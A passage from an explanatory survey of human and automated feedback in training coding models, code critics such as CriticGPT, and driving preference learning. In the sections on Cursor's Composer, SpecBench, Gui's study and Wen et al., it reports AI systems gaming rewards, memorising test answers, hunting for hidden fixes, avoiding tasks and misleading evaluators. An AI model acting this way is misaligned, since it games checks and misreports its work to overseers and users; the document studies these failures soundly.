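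On APPS, a collection of 10,000 problems from coding websites, CodeRL solved 2.7% of the test problems on the first attempt. A model with 6 billion parameters trained only by imitation solved 1.8%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because Le and colleagues also improved the model's pretraining and let it revise programs after seeing the results of example tests.

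The usual reward is now simpler. According to *ExecuCritic* (2026), a program gets 1 if it passes all the hidden tests and 0 otherwise, and training typically uses GRPO. ExecuCritic adds an AI critic that writes a critique and a score for each program. The critic trains on the coding model's latest output so that it learns to recognise the model's current mistakes.

Tasks have also grown from short puzzles to changes in real software. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) reports that developers typically take a copy of a public project from just before someone fixed a bug. The model gets the copy and a description of the bug, and hidden tests check its fix. Cursor also creates tasks by having an agent delete a feature from a working project. The model must rebuild the feature, and the project's tests supply the reward. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as the previous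 version.

People don't judge the model's output in this kind of training, but much of the training still depends on earlier work by developers, who wrote the original projects, described the bugs and wrote many of the tests.

### Designers' sketches, comments and rankings

Unit tests cannot measure whether a web page looks good. In *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*, Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2025) tested four ways for experts to give feedback on this. At Apple, 21 professional designers spent about ten minutes on each, using pages written by Qwen2.5-Coder, an open coding model with 32 billion parameters.

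- For rankings, they picked the better of two pages.
- For comments, they wrote a list of criticisms of one page.
- For sketches, they marked places on a page and wrote a note about each.
- For revisions, they edited the page themselves in design software.

The researchers turned all of this feedback into comparisons. When a designer gave comments or sketches, a language model rewrote the page's code to follow the advice, and the researchers counted the new version as better than the old one. They also counted a designer's own revision as better than the original.

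To check the quality of these comparisons, six members of the research team looked at pairs of pages without knowing which one was supposed to be better:

| Type of feedback | Items collected | Researchers agreed with the label | Effect of training on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings | 1,063 | 49.2% | None, or slightly worse |
| Comments | 152 | 57.3% | None, or slightly worse |
| Sketches | 181 | 63.6% | Best result |
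| Revisions | 64 | 76.1% | Better than the original model |

Ranking was the fastest method. Designers ranked nearly five pairs a minute, but took about three and a half minutes to make one revision. However, researchers agreed with the designers' rankings no more often than chance. Wu and colleagues suggest that designers often had to choose between two pages with different flaws, and that reasonable people weigh those flaws differently. A revision avoids this difficulty because it usually fixes a flaw and leaves the rest of the page unchanged.

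The study's design put rankings at a disadvantage. An automatic score had removed the worst three quarters of the pages before the designers saw any, so most of the easy choices were gone. Comments and sketches also benefited from the language model that carried out the advice. The low agreement therefore shows only that ranking similar pages produced very noisy labels, not that experts can't rank pages.

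The reward model scored each page from a screenshot and a description of the page. Training pushed the preferred page's score above the other's by a fixed margin, a slightly different rule from the Bradley–Terry loss. The researchers added pairs labelled by an existing automatic model because the designers had seen few bad pages.

Next, the coding model wrote about 400,000 pages, 32 for each description. The reward model scored them, and the researchers paired the best page for each description with a random one. They trained the coding model on these pairs with ORPO, a method related to DPO that does not need a copy of the starting model.

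In 405 blind comparisons, the model trained on sketches did best, probably because there were almost three times as many sketches as revisions. When the researchers used the same reward model to train Qwen3-Coder, a newer model with 30 billion parameters, judges preferred its pages to those of OpenAI's much larger GPT-5, a striking result for 181 sketches. However, the only judges were the six researchers on the team who had checked the labels. They also saw only still images, so they couldn't tell whether a page's buttons worked.

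### Votes on running programs

In *BIGCODEARENA*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) let people use programs before judging them. Visitors to their public website typed a request, and two anonymous models each wrote a program. The site ran both programs and showed them only when both were ready, so that a faster model had no advantage. Visitors could try the programs, for example by playing a game or clicking through a web page, and edit the code before voting for one program, a tie or "both bad".

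In five months the site collected 14,123 conversations with ten models. Its users were visitors from open-source communities and 15 volunteer experts. The researchers kept only conversations in which the user had sent at least two requests and run the code, which left 4,731 votes. They ranked the ten models with the Bradley–Terry model but did not train any of them on the votes.

They also used the votes to test AI judges, the kind of model that could supply a reward in training. Each judge read the conversation and chose program A, program B or a tie, once from the code alone and once with the results of running it, such as screenshots or error messages. The table shows how often five of the 15 judges matched the human vote:

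| Judge | Code only | Code and results |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 63.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7% | 62.3% |
| InternVL3-38B | 55.9% | 48.0% |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3% | 46.8% |

Thirteen of the 15 judges improved, and the gains were largest for diagrams and games. On diagrams, Qwen's accuracy rose from 56% to 77%. The two InternVL models got worse, possibly because they handled the screenshots badly. The best judge still disagreed with people about a third of the time, but people had the advantage of using the program, while the judges saw only its initial screens.

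Zhuo and colleagues argue that people also need to run code to judge it reliably. This is plausible, and they cite earlier studies showing that programmers often misjudge code they have only read. But every vote they kept came from someone who had run the code, so they can't tell from their own data how much running it changed people's choices.

### Accepted and rejected suggestions

A code editor can collect human judgements without asking for them. Cursor's Tab feature suggests the next edit as a developer types, and the developer presses Tab to accept it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) explains how Cursor trains the Tab model on these choices. At the time, Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day.

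The model has to learn when to suggest nothing, because a stream of wrong suggestions is distracting. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance that the developer accepts is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model should show a suggestion only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%, the break-even point. A suggestion with a 40% chance has an expected reward of 0.15, while one with a 10% chance has an expected reward of −0.15.

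More generally, if acceptance earns a and rejection costs c, the model should show a suggestion when

p > c / (a + c)

If the reward for acceptance equals the penalty for rejection, the threshold is 50%. A reward of 0.25 and a penalty of 0.75 raise it to 75%. With no penalty, the model should always show a suggestion. Only the ratio of the two values affects the threshold. Cursor's real reward also depends on the size of a suggestion and on jumps to other places in the code.

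The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and developers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the old model made 100 suggestions and developers accepted 30, the new one would make 79 and developers would accept about 38% of them, or about 30. Rejected suggestions would fall from 70 to 49. The improvement therefore seems to have come almost entirely from leaving out suggestions that developers would have rejected.

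The developer's choice gives the reward directly, so there is no separate reward model. But Cursor needs new choices after every update. Releasing a new version and collecting enough data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

A missing keystroke is also ambiguous. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of this system that counts a suggestion as rejected if the developer doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. A developer who is still reading, or who types the same code by hand, gives the same signal as one who thinks the suggestion is wrong.

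*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Tencent that learns from what developers do after a suggestion. The system records the code before and after the cursor when it makes the suggestion. When the developer moves elsewhere, it takes the code that is now between those two sections, has another language model trim it to the length of a reasonable suggestion, and trains the model to produce the result. The model can therefore learn from a rejected suggestion what the developer wanted, which it can't learn from a reward of −0.25. The acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%.

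In 2026 Cursor extended its method from suggestions to Composer, its model for whole tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe turning users' responses into rewards and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. In A/B tests, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.3% more often, and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied replies. These gains are modest, but code staying in a project is better evidence of quality than a user accepting a suggestion moments after it appears.

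The model also learned to exploit flaws in the reward. Cursor had been discarding examples that contained a broken tool call, so the model learned to make one when it was likely to fail a task. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. A reward of zero for doing nothing works well for autocomplete, where making no suggestion is often right, but it lets an agent avoid its task without penalty. Cursor fixed both problems by changing the reward.

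The team argues that such tricks are more likely to be caught in real use, because users complain about each one. This is true of broken tool calls, but less true of faults that users like or don't notice. OpenAI's users liked the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, and a developer may not notice a security hole in code for years.

### How much of RLHF each system keeps

None of the coding systems here combines all three parts of InstructGPT's method, which were human comparisons, a reward model and reinforcement learning:

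| System | Who or what judges | Learned reward model | How the policy learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' repairs | People, in writing, with tests as a filter | No | Supervised fine-tuning |
| CodeRL | Unit tests | No | Reinforcement learning and imitation |
| Apple's interface models | Designers | Yes | ORPO on pairs chosen by the reward model |
| Cursor Tab | Users, by accepting or rejecting | No | Reinforcement learning |
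| Echo | Users, through their final code | No | Training on that code |

Apple's system is the closest to RLHF as InstructGPT used it, differing only in the last step. Cursor Tab is RLHF in a broad sense, since it uses human feedback and reinforcement learning, but it has no comparisons or reward model. CodeRL and today's training on hidden tests share only reinforcement learning with RLHF. Chen and colleagues' method and Echo use human judgement but no reinforcement learning. BigCodeArena collects the kind of comparisons RLHF needs but uses them for evaluation.

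### Passing tests without doing the job

Tests cannot fully replace people, because a program can pass them without doing what its user wanted. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the size of this gap on 30 large tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. Coding agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, but not a second set that checked the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test might require both in one query.

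Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests but scored lower on the hidden ones. The largest gap between the two scores was 21 percentage points on projects under 10,000 lines of code and 100 points on those over 25,000 lines. The larger gaps grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in project size, although size explained about a fifth of the variation. One agent, asked to write a compiler, produced 2,900 lines of code that looked up the test inputs in a table and returned memorised answers.

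Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which is too broad. A database that can join tables and group rows, but fails when a query needs both, may be unfinished. The gap is a good measure of how much visible tests overstate a program's quality, but failures like this make it unreliable for estimating how often agents cheat. Stronger models had smaller gaps, which fits the idea that some failures come from lack of skill.

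In November 2026 Gui published a direct study of how nine coding models behaved on 20 difficult tasks from three large open-source projects, with three attempts at each task. He had removed the real fixes and blocked internet access, so there was no answer to find, but nearly every model still searched the project's history for the later fix. Some went on to search the rest of the computer. The models did this mostly on the hardest problems. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, whose only flagged action was a reasonable step for the task. Gui did not test OpenAI's models.

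Gui believes the models learned this shortcut in training environments where the answer really was available. He did not train models to test the idea, but Cursor has reported such cases. During training, Composer 2.5 found a leftover cache file and used it to work out what a deleted function had looked like. In another task, it decompiled Java files to reconstruct the interface of a third-party library. Cursor found both workarounds with tools that monitor the model.

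An unbiased test suite can therefore still reward the wrong behaviour, just as a reward model can. More hidden tests help against memorised answers, but they can't show whether the model copied a correct fix. Finding that out requires a person or a program to check how the model reached its answer.

### What maintainers would merge

Even code that passes its tests without cheating may not be good enough to use. In open-source projects, maintainers review each proposed change and decide whether to merge it into the official version. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 changes written by AI models. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of bug fixing, and the maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

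The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR used this figure as its baseline, so a model whose changes were accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers as judges than on the tests.

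Some rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests were not meant to check. Others broke different parts of the program or did not fix the bug, so the tests also missed the kind of errors they are supposed to catch.

The models had one attempt and no chance to respond to a reviewer, as a human developer normally would, so the result does not show that they can't write acceptable code. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. But reinforcement learning on tests gives the same reward to a change that maintainers would merge and one they would send back, if both pass the tests, so it does not directly train models to write code that maintainers would merge.

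Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that developers often write tests for one particular change, and these may reject a different solution that works just as well. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample, where maintainers reviewed failed changes for 27 of the bugs and found only one bug for which the tests had rejected a valid fix.

Tests are cheap and consistent enough to supply rewards at a scale that no group of reviewers could match, and they may be all that training needs for short, well-defined problems. On larger projects, they don't check much of what a reviewer looks for. But human review has limits too, which may be why the maintainers rejected almost a third of the changes that had already been merged. OpenAI built CriticGPT, a model that writes criticism of code, to help people find more faults.

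## CriticGPT, a model that helps people judge code

When a labeler misses a bug, the reward model learns that the buggy program is good. In 2024, OpenAI trained CriticGPT from GPT-4 to help labelers miss fewer bugs. Unlike the AI critic in *Constitutional AI*, it was meant to help a person make the judgement.

### Errors that people do not see

RLHF can reward only what human evaluators notice. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) separates problems that better practice could solve from "fundamental" ones that would require something other than RLHF. The first group includes careless labelers and labelers who lack information, such as those who couldn't see that a simulated hand was only in front of an object, not grasping it. The second includes tasks that people judge badly even with full information and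 plenty of time, and misleading outputs, since a policy can earn approval by sounding confident when it is wrong.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tried to measure this effect with two models of 7 billion parameters. One chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The other wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each one. The students could write their own tests and run the code.

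The researchers trained both models with PPO. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and one on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements of code to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem. Each problem had 34 tests on average. In a pilot study, evaluators had written only two or three simple tests per program.

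Training hardly changed how often the models were right, but it changed the evaluators' verdicts:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

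The last column covers only cases where the model was wrong both before and after training. After training, the coding model's wrong programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests, and the programs often passed them all. When the researchers used true correctness as the reward, the models improved and misled people far less often.

These numbers are disputed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code for the experiments and found major bugs that they believe made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claim. A reader commenting on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, reports that Wen defends the setup as realistic. The three critics accept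 that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The argument for that incentive remains strong, but Wen's figures do not reliably measure its size.

### Critiques of summaries

Two years before CriticGPT, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a model could help people find faults in summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. The OpenAI team used supervised fine-tuning to train models to write summaries and criticise them. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the setting was a video game.

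Labelers then looked for as many faults as they could in summaries of longer texts. Some worked alone, while others saw eight critiques from the model, which they could accept, edit or ignore. Those who saw the critiques found about 50% more faults. They criticised 78% of the model's own summaries, while labelers working alone criticised 54%.

Some of those extra faults might have been false alarms that the labelers accepted too readily. To check, the researchers had people write misleading summaries, each with a subtle, deliberate flaw. Labelers found the flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without it. The people who wrote the summaries judged about the same share of criticisms valid in both conditions (71% and 73%). So the help did lead labelers to more real flaws, although even with it they missed most of the planted ones.

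To compare how well a model detects faults with how well it explains them, Saunders and colleagues had a model write two summaries and chose the better one in two ways. The first used the model's own estimate of whether each summary was flawed, and the second used its written critiques, which people judged for validity and severity. If the first method picks better summaries, the model can detect faults that it does not explain.

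Written critiques did better on addition and reading comprehension, but the first method did better on summaries, and that gap did not shrink as models grew. Part of the gap may arise because a model could recognise a careless labeler's writing style and guess that a summary was flawed without knowing what was wrong with it.

### Bugs inserted on purpose

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) moved from critiquing summaries to critiquing code and added reinforcement learning. CriticGPT takes a question and a program written to answer it, and lists quoted passages with a comment on each. In one example, a function was supposed to open only files inside the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's program checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir", which is also true of a file in "/safedir2". CriticGPT's comment was that similarly named folders could defeat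 the check.

Training such a critic on ordinary programs is difficult because nobody knows which bugs they contain. Labelers may not be able to tell whether an obscure criticism is right, or notice that a critique has missed a serious bug. The team therefore paid labelers to add subtle bugs to ChatGPT's answers. One labeler changed a function that made several separate lists so that it returned the same list several times, so editing one would change them all.

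After inserting a bug, the labeler described it as if they had found it in a code review. They also ran an existing AI critic three times and were supposed to check that it missed the bug at least once. The researchers didn't strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

The same labeler then compared four critiques of the altered program. Three came from models and the fourth was the labeler's own description of the bug. For each critique, the labeler answered these questions on a scale from 1 to 7:

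- Did it mention the inserted bug?
- Did it miss any other clear and severe problem?
- Did it contain a nitpick, meaning a trivial complaint?
- Did it contain a fake problem?
- How concise was it?
- How good was it overall, compared with the others?

Labelers often disagreed about which critique of an ordinary program was better, but agreed much more when they had a known bug to check for. Critics trained without inserted bugs did far worse in automated tests. The team attributes this to the noisier labels.

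### Training the critic with RLHF

The rest of the training closely followed ChatGPT's. OpenAI trained a reward model on the labelers' overall rankings of critiques, then used it to train CriticGPT with PPO. Extrapolating from smaller models, McAleese and colleagues estimated that an ordinary ChatGPT model would need about 30 times as much pretraining compute to catch as many inserted bugs as CriticGPT.

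Longer critiques catch more bugs, but they also contain more nitpicks and invented problems. The team added a search step to control this trade-off without retraining. A program makes the critic quote part of the code and comment on it, and samples four versions. It keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, makes the critic add another quotation and comment to each, and repeats the process. After four rounds it has 28 critiques and picks the one with the highest value of

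reward model score + bonus × number of quoted passages

Suppose a critique with two comments scores 1.0 and one with five comments scores 0.7. With a bonus of 0.05 per comment, the totals are 1.10 and 0.95, so the shorter critique ranks higher. Raising the bonus to 0.2 makes the totals 1.4 and 1.7, and the longer one ranks higher. CriticGPT's usual setting produced four comments on average.

The researchers did not know which setting would be best for RLHF. To find out, they would have had to collect separate training data at each setting, which was too expensive.

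### People, the model and both together

The team compared CriticGPT with reviewers from the pool that labeled ChatGPT's training data. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program, which they could run. Some programs contained inserted bugs, and others contained natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made and an earlier labeler had noticed. The inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to find.

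CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than the reviewers did, and labelers preferred its critiques to theirs more than 80% of the time. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because the reviewers made fewer comments. Some reviewers also didn't know particular programming libraries, and some of the bugs were hard to spot. The researchers accept that better reviewers could probably beat the model.

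In the combined condition, a reviewer started with CriticGPT's comments already filled in. Reviewers often deleted some of them but less often added their own. The last column of the table covers natural bugs only:

| Who wrote the critique | Completeness | Nitpicks and invented bugs | Preferred to an unassisted person's critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Lowest | Fewest | – |
| CriticGPT alone | Much higher | Most | 62.8% |
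| Person with CriticGPT | About the same as CriticGPT alone | In between | 60.4% |

People helped mainly by removing false claims. At a given level of completeness, the teams made fewer false claims than the models alone did at any search setting. But labelers did not clearly prefer the teams' critiques overall to CriticGPT's own, since the difference between 60.4% and 62.8% is within the margin of error.

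### What "60% of the time" measures

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), the public announcement of CriticGPT, says that people who get its help to review code "outperform those without help 60% of the time". The figure is based on how often another labeler preferred a critique by a person with CriticGPT to a critique of the same program by a person without it, which was slightly more than 60% of the time. It doesn't measure how many bugs they found. If the help made no difference, the result would be 50%.

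The judges saw a description of one bug in each program, but their preference also depended on style and general usefulness. The 60.4% result covers only natural bugs that a person had already caught once, so it is weak evidence about the bugs labelers usually miss, which were the reason for building CriticGPT. The results on inserted bugs are better evidence about missed bugs, though people made the inserted bugs deliberately, and such bugs differ from the mistakes models make on their own.

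### Answers that a labeler had called flawless

The team also ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that one labeler had rated "flawless". Most of these tasks did not involve code. Whenever the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer decided the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second labelers who checked flawless-rated answers without critiques gave similarly poor ratings to only 6%.

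This shows that CriticGPT can be useful outside the subject it was trained on. However, the two percentages do not isolate the effect of reading a critique, because the 24% comes only from answers the critic had flagged. Part of the difference may reflect the critic's skill at choosing which answers to recheck. That skill would still be valuable to a developer who can't check everything twice.

### Where CriticGPT fell short

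CriticGPT worked on short programs. It could not examine several files or explore a whole project, and the researchers did not test it on bugs spread across many parts of a program. It still invented problems fairly often, and OpenAI acknowledges that labelers sometimes made mistakes after reading them. In the published samples it also exaggerated minor issues. For example, it called a program a possible security risk even though the program opened files only for reading.

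In another experiment, people had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a difficult contest problem worked, without running either. Critiques from an early GPT-4-sized critic made no significant difference. The researchers needed many attempts to get a correct solution to each problem but used only one critique per solution, so the critic may have needed more computing power.

McAleese and colleagues did not train a coding model on the improved labels. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better models, which is reasonable but untested. They warn that a critic with consistent biases could pass them on to every labeler who uses it. The reward model would then learn those biases, whereas errors that differ from one labeler to the next would partly cancel out.

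### Trained critics after CriticGPT

By 2025 OpenAI had moved on to a more capable reviewer. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), whose lead author had worked on CriticGPT, describes that model as designed for simpler tasks and unsuitable for practical use. The new reviewer can explore a whole project and run its code. GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it had both abilities, and special training improved it further.

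OpenAI also made the new reviewer comment less often, because developers ignore a tool that wastes their time. Its rule works like Cursor Tab's reward but also counts the time a developer spends checking:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

If a correct comment saves 30 minutes, checking any comment takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 10, the expected value of a comment is 40 × P(correct) − 15 minutes. The reviewer should therefore comment only if it is at least 37.5% sure. A critic used in training can comment when it is less sure, because its false alarms don't take up a developer's time. For this reason, Trębacz and colleagues recommend separate critics for training and for helping people.

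Developers at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This is better evidence of usefulness than a preference between two critiques, but it doesn't show how many bugs the reviewer missed. The reviewer and the coding model are the same underlying model, so they may share weaknesses. OpenAI had seen no sign that the coding model was learning to evade review, but it had no direct way to measure this.

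*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on written feedback. According to the survey, a common reason models fail to correct themselves is that they have the same blind spots when checking an answer as when writing it. Using a separately trained critic helps, as does letting the critic consult test or search results. Even when a test correctly reports an error, however, the critic can still blame the wrong part of the program.

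*RLAC* (2025) uses a program or other outside tool to check the critic. The critic names one likely fault in an answer, such as an input the code can't handle, and the tool tests for it. The critic gets a reward only if the fault is real. If it invented the fault, the model that wrote the answer gets the reward instead. The trained critic worked better than a fixed one, and the method beat two earlier ones on code with only 9% of the training data. However, it needs a reliable way to check each fault, which is often missing in the open-ended tasks people need help with.

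Critiques can also improve a reward model directly. In *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model at Meta to write a critique before giving its score. During training, they kept only critiques that agreed with existing preference labels. The model's accuracy was 3.7–7.3% higher than that of standard reward models and AI judges. This method makes better use of the labels but can't correct a label if the labeler missed a fault.

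### Whether people still add anything

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) note in *Human-AI Complementarity* that CriticGPT did better than individual people, but that teams of people using CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT alone. That is true of finding bugs, though the teams made fewer false claims. The researchers looked for a better division of labour between people and AI on a different task, checking the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini models.

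The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for a majority vote of people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, while the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Giving only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The team then tried nine ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. Only one significantly improved their accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3% for individuals. It showed the AI's search results and quotations from sources but left out its reasoning and verdict. This help raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's own verdict was right, and didn't lower it when the verdict was wrong. People who also saw the reasoning and verdict did even better when the AI was right, but they also followed it when it was wrong. CriticGPT's comments are closer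 to this second kind of help, since they tell the reviewer what is wrong with the code.

Overall accuracy reached 91.3% with a majority vote of people who saw the evidence. Some of the gain over 89.3% may have come from practice, because the unassisted ratings dated from an earlier round and many of the same people could take part again. In a later round, unassisted individuals averaged 82.7% across all the sentences. The evidence no longer helped people on the difficult sentences, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Even without help, these more practised people still improved on the AI alone, raising the combined accuracy to 90.3%.

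## Driving research on simulated traffic and driving styles

Stiennon and colleagues contrasted driving with summarising when they suggested that imitating human drivers might be less safe than training on human preferences. Mistakes on the road are far more serious than mistakes in a summary, which do little harm and which a reader can find by checking the original. Researchers have since applied preference methods to simulated traffic, driving styles and emergency decisions, although in several of these projects nobody compared two outputs during training.

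### What imitation misses

A planner is the part of a self-driving system that chooses the car's path for the next few seconds. It usually learns by imitation, trained to reduce the distance between its path and a human driver's. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why a path close to the human one may still be dangerous. During overtaking, a small deviation can take the car out of its lane or into another vehicle. When the car ahead brakes suddenly, stopping two metres too late gets the same penalty as stopping two metres too early, though only the first is likely to cause a crash.

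Imitation also favours common behaviour. Li, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that ordinary driving dominates the recordings. A planner trained on them therefore tends to wait behind a cyclist, even where some drivers would pass in the opposite lane.

### Learning driving rewards from pairs of paths

Learning from driving preferences is older than InstructGPT. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues learned driving rewards by asking people to compare trajectories. They reasoned that people find it hard to demonstrate an aggressive manoeuvre or to say how much reward it should get.

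*Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) shows what such a comparison can look like. A person sees two trajectories for a simulated car that shares the road with one other car. The reward is a weighted sum of seven features:

R(trajectory) = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₇f₇

The features cover the car's distance from the lane centre, the road edge and other cars, its heading and speed, and whether it keeps to the right lane and avoids reversing. The researchers chose the features, so they needed the comparisons only to determine the weights.

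Suppose trajectory A overtakes and trajectory B stays behind. A gains two units on the speed feature, loses one unit on the distance feature and otherwise matches B. A person who prefers B must give distance more than twice the weight of speed. The next pair could then test whether distance matters four times as much as speed to that person.

Sadigh and colleagues automated this choice of questions. Their method gives every possible set of weights a probability, then generates the pair of trajectories whose comparison should rule out the most sets. In simulated driving, it found the right reward faster than methods that did not select their questions or did not generate new trajectories for them.

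Learning seven weights takes far fewer comparisons than training neural networks like those Christiano and colleagues used for Atari games in the same year. But the reward can't represent a preference that the features leave out. For example, a passenger who dislikes sudden braking couldn't directly teach that to a car with these seven features.

### How people drive and how they want to be driven

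Having a car imitate its owner's driving only makes sense if the owner wants to be driven that way. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested whether people do, using 15 students in a driving simulator. The students first drove a 9.6-mile route. In a later session, they rode as passengers in simulated cars with four driving styles: their own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. The researchers didn't tell the students that one of the styles was their own, and disguised it by changing the scenery and smoothing the steering.

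Nine of the 15 participants preferred a different style from their own on at least one of four driving tasks. On average, participants wanted a more defensive style than their own. On each task, 80–93% preferred the style they believed was closest to theirs, but 46–67% misidentified their own style. One participant complained that a car left more room than they would have, although the car was copying their driving.

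The sample was small and young, the simulator did not move, and the participants could choose among only four styles. Their preference for defensive driving was statistically significant on only two of the four tasks, and on one task their average choice was slightly more aggressive than their own driving. The study is still good evidence that demonstrations can teach the wrong style. It also suggests that a single label such as "defensive" is too crude, because people want different styles in different situations.

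### Realistic traffic from human choices

Developers test self-driving software in simulators, which need other cars that behave like real ones. Cao, Ivanovic and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback for Realistic Traffic Simulation*, used human judgement to improve this simulated traffic. In their method, TrafficRLHF, the policy is a traffic model that moves all the vehicles in a simulated scene.

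The method has the main parts of InstructGPT's:

1. The researchers took 500 scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. A traffic model called CTG generated five possible futures for each scene.
2. Labelers watched videos of the five futures and picked the most realistic one, or said that none was realistic. They needed driving experience but no special expertise.
3. Each pick became four comparisons, with the chosen future preferred to each of the others. If a labeler rejected all five, the researchers treated the recorded scene as preferred to the generated ones.
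4. A reward model learned from these pairs with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. Its score for a scene is the average of its scores over time.
5. The researchers fine-tuned the traffic model with a version of PPO, adding the reward model's score to the original training loss.

The combined objective is

total = original loss + α × learned score

with the learned score acting as a cost for unrealistic traffic. For CTG, α was 0.1. Keeping the original loss discourages the model from pursuing the learned score at the expense of everything else, much as the KL penalty does for language models.

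With the "none" option, labelers don't have to endorse bad traffic. But when a labeler chooses it, the recorded scene counts as preferred even though nobody judged it. The reward model then partly learns to distinguish recorded traffic from generated traffic, which it could learn without labelers. Cao and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

They tested the result on 100 other scenes. CTG accepts guidance, an extra goal that steers the traffic as the model generates it, so they repeated the test with five kinds. The failure rate is the average share of vehicles in a scene that collide or leave the road. Realism deviation measures how far acceleration, and sudden changes in it, differ from the recordings. Lower is better for both:

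| Guidance | Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Realism deviation before | Realism deviation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | 16.5% | 15.2% | 0.359 | 0.361 |
| Target speed | 17.9% | 15.6% | 0.855 | 0.732 |
| No collision | 27.1% | 5.4% | 0.569 | 0.376 |
| No off-road driving | 45.5% | 21.4% | 0.501 | 0.392 |
| Goal waypoint | 38.7% | 34.1% | 0.564 | 0.734 |

Failures fell most, by 80%, with "no collision" guidance, which the team had also used to generate the futures for labeling. Realism became clearly worse with goal-waypoint guidance, which directs vehicles towards set positions. The researchers suspect that this guidance outweighed the reward model's influence.

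The team used only 400 labelled scenes for training and 100 for validation. Accuracy levelled off quickly but became more variable as the training set grew. They suspected overfitting and chose a reward model trained on only 200 samples. It still reduced failures in two other traffic models, from 31.4% to 23% for BITS and from 39% to 22% for TrafficGen.

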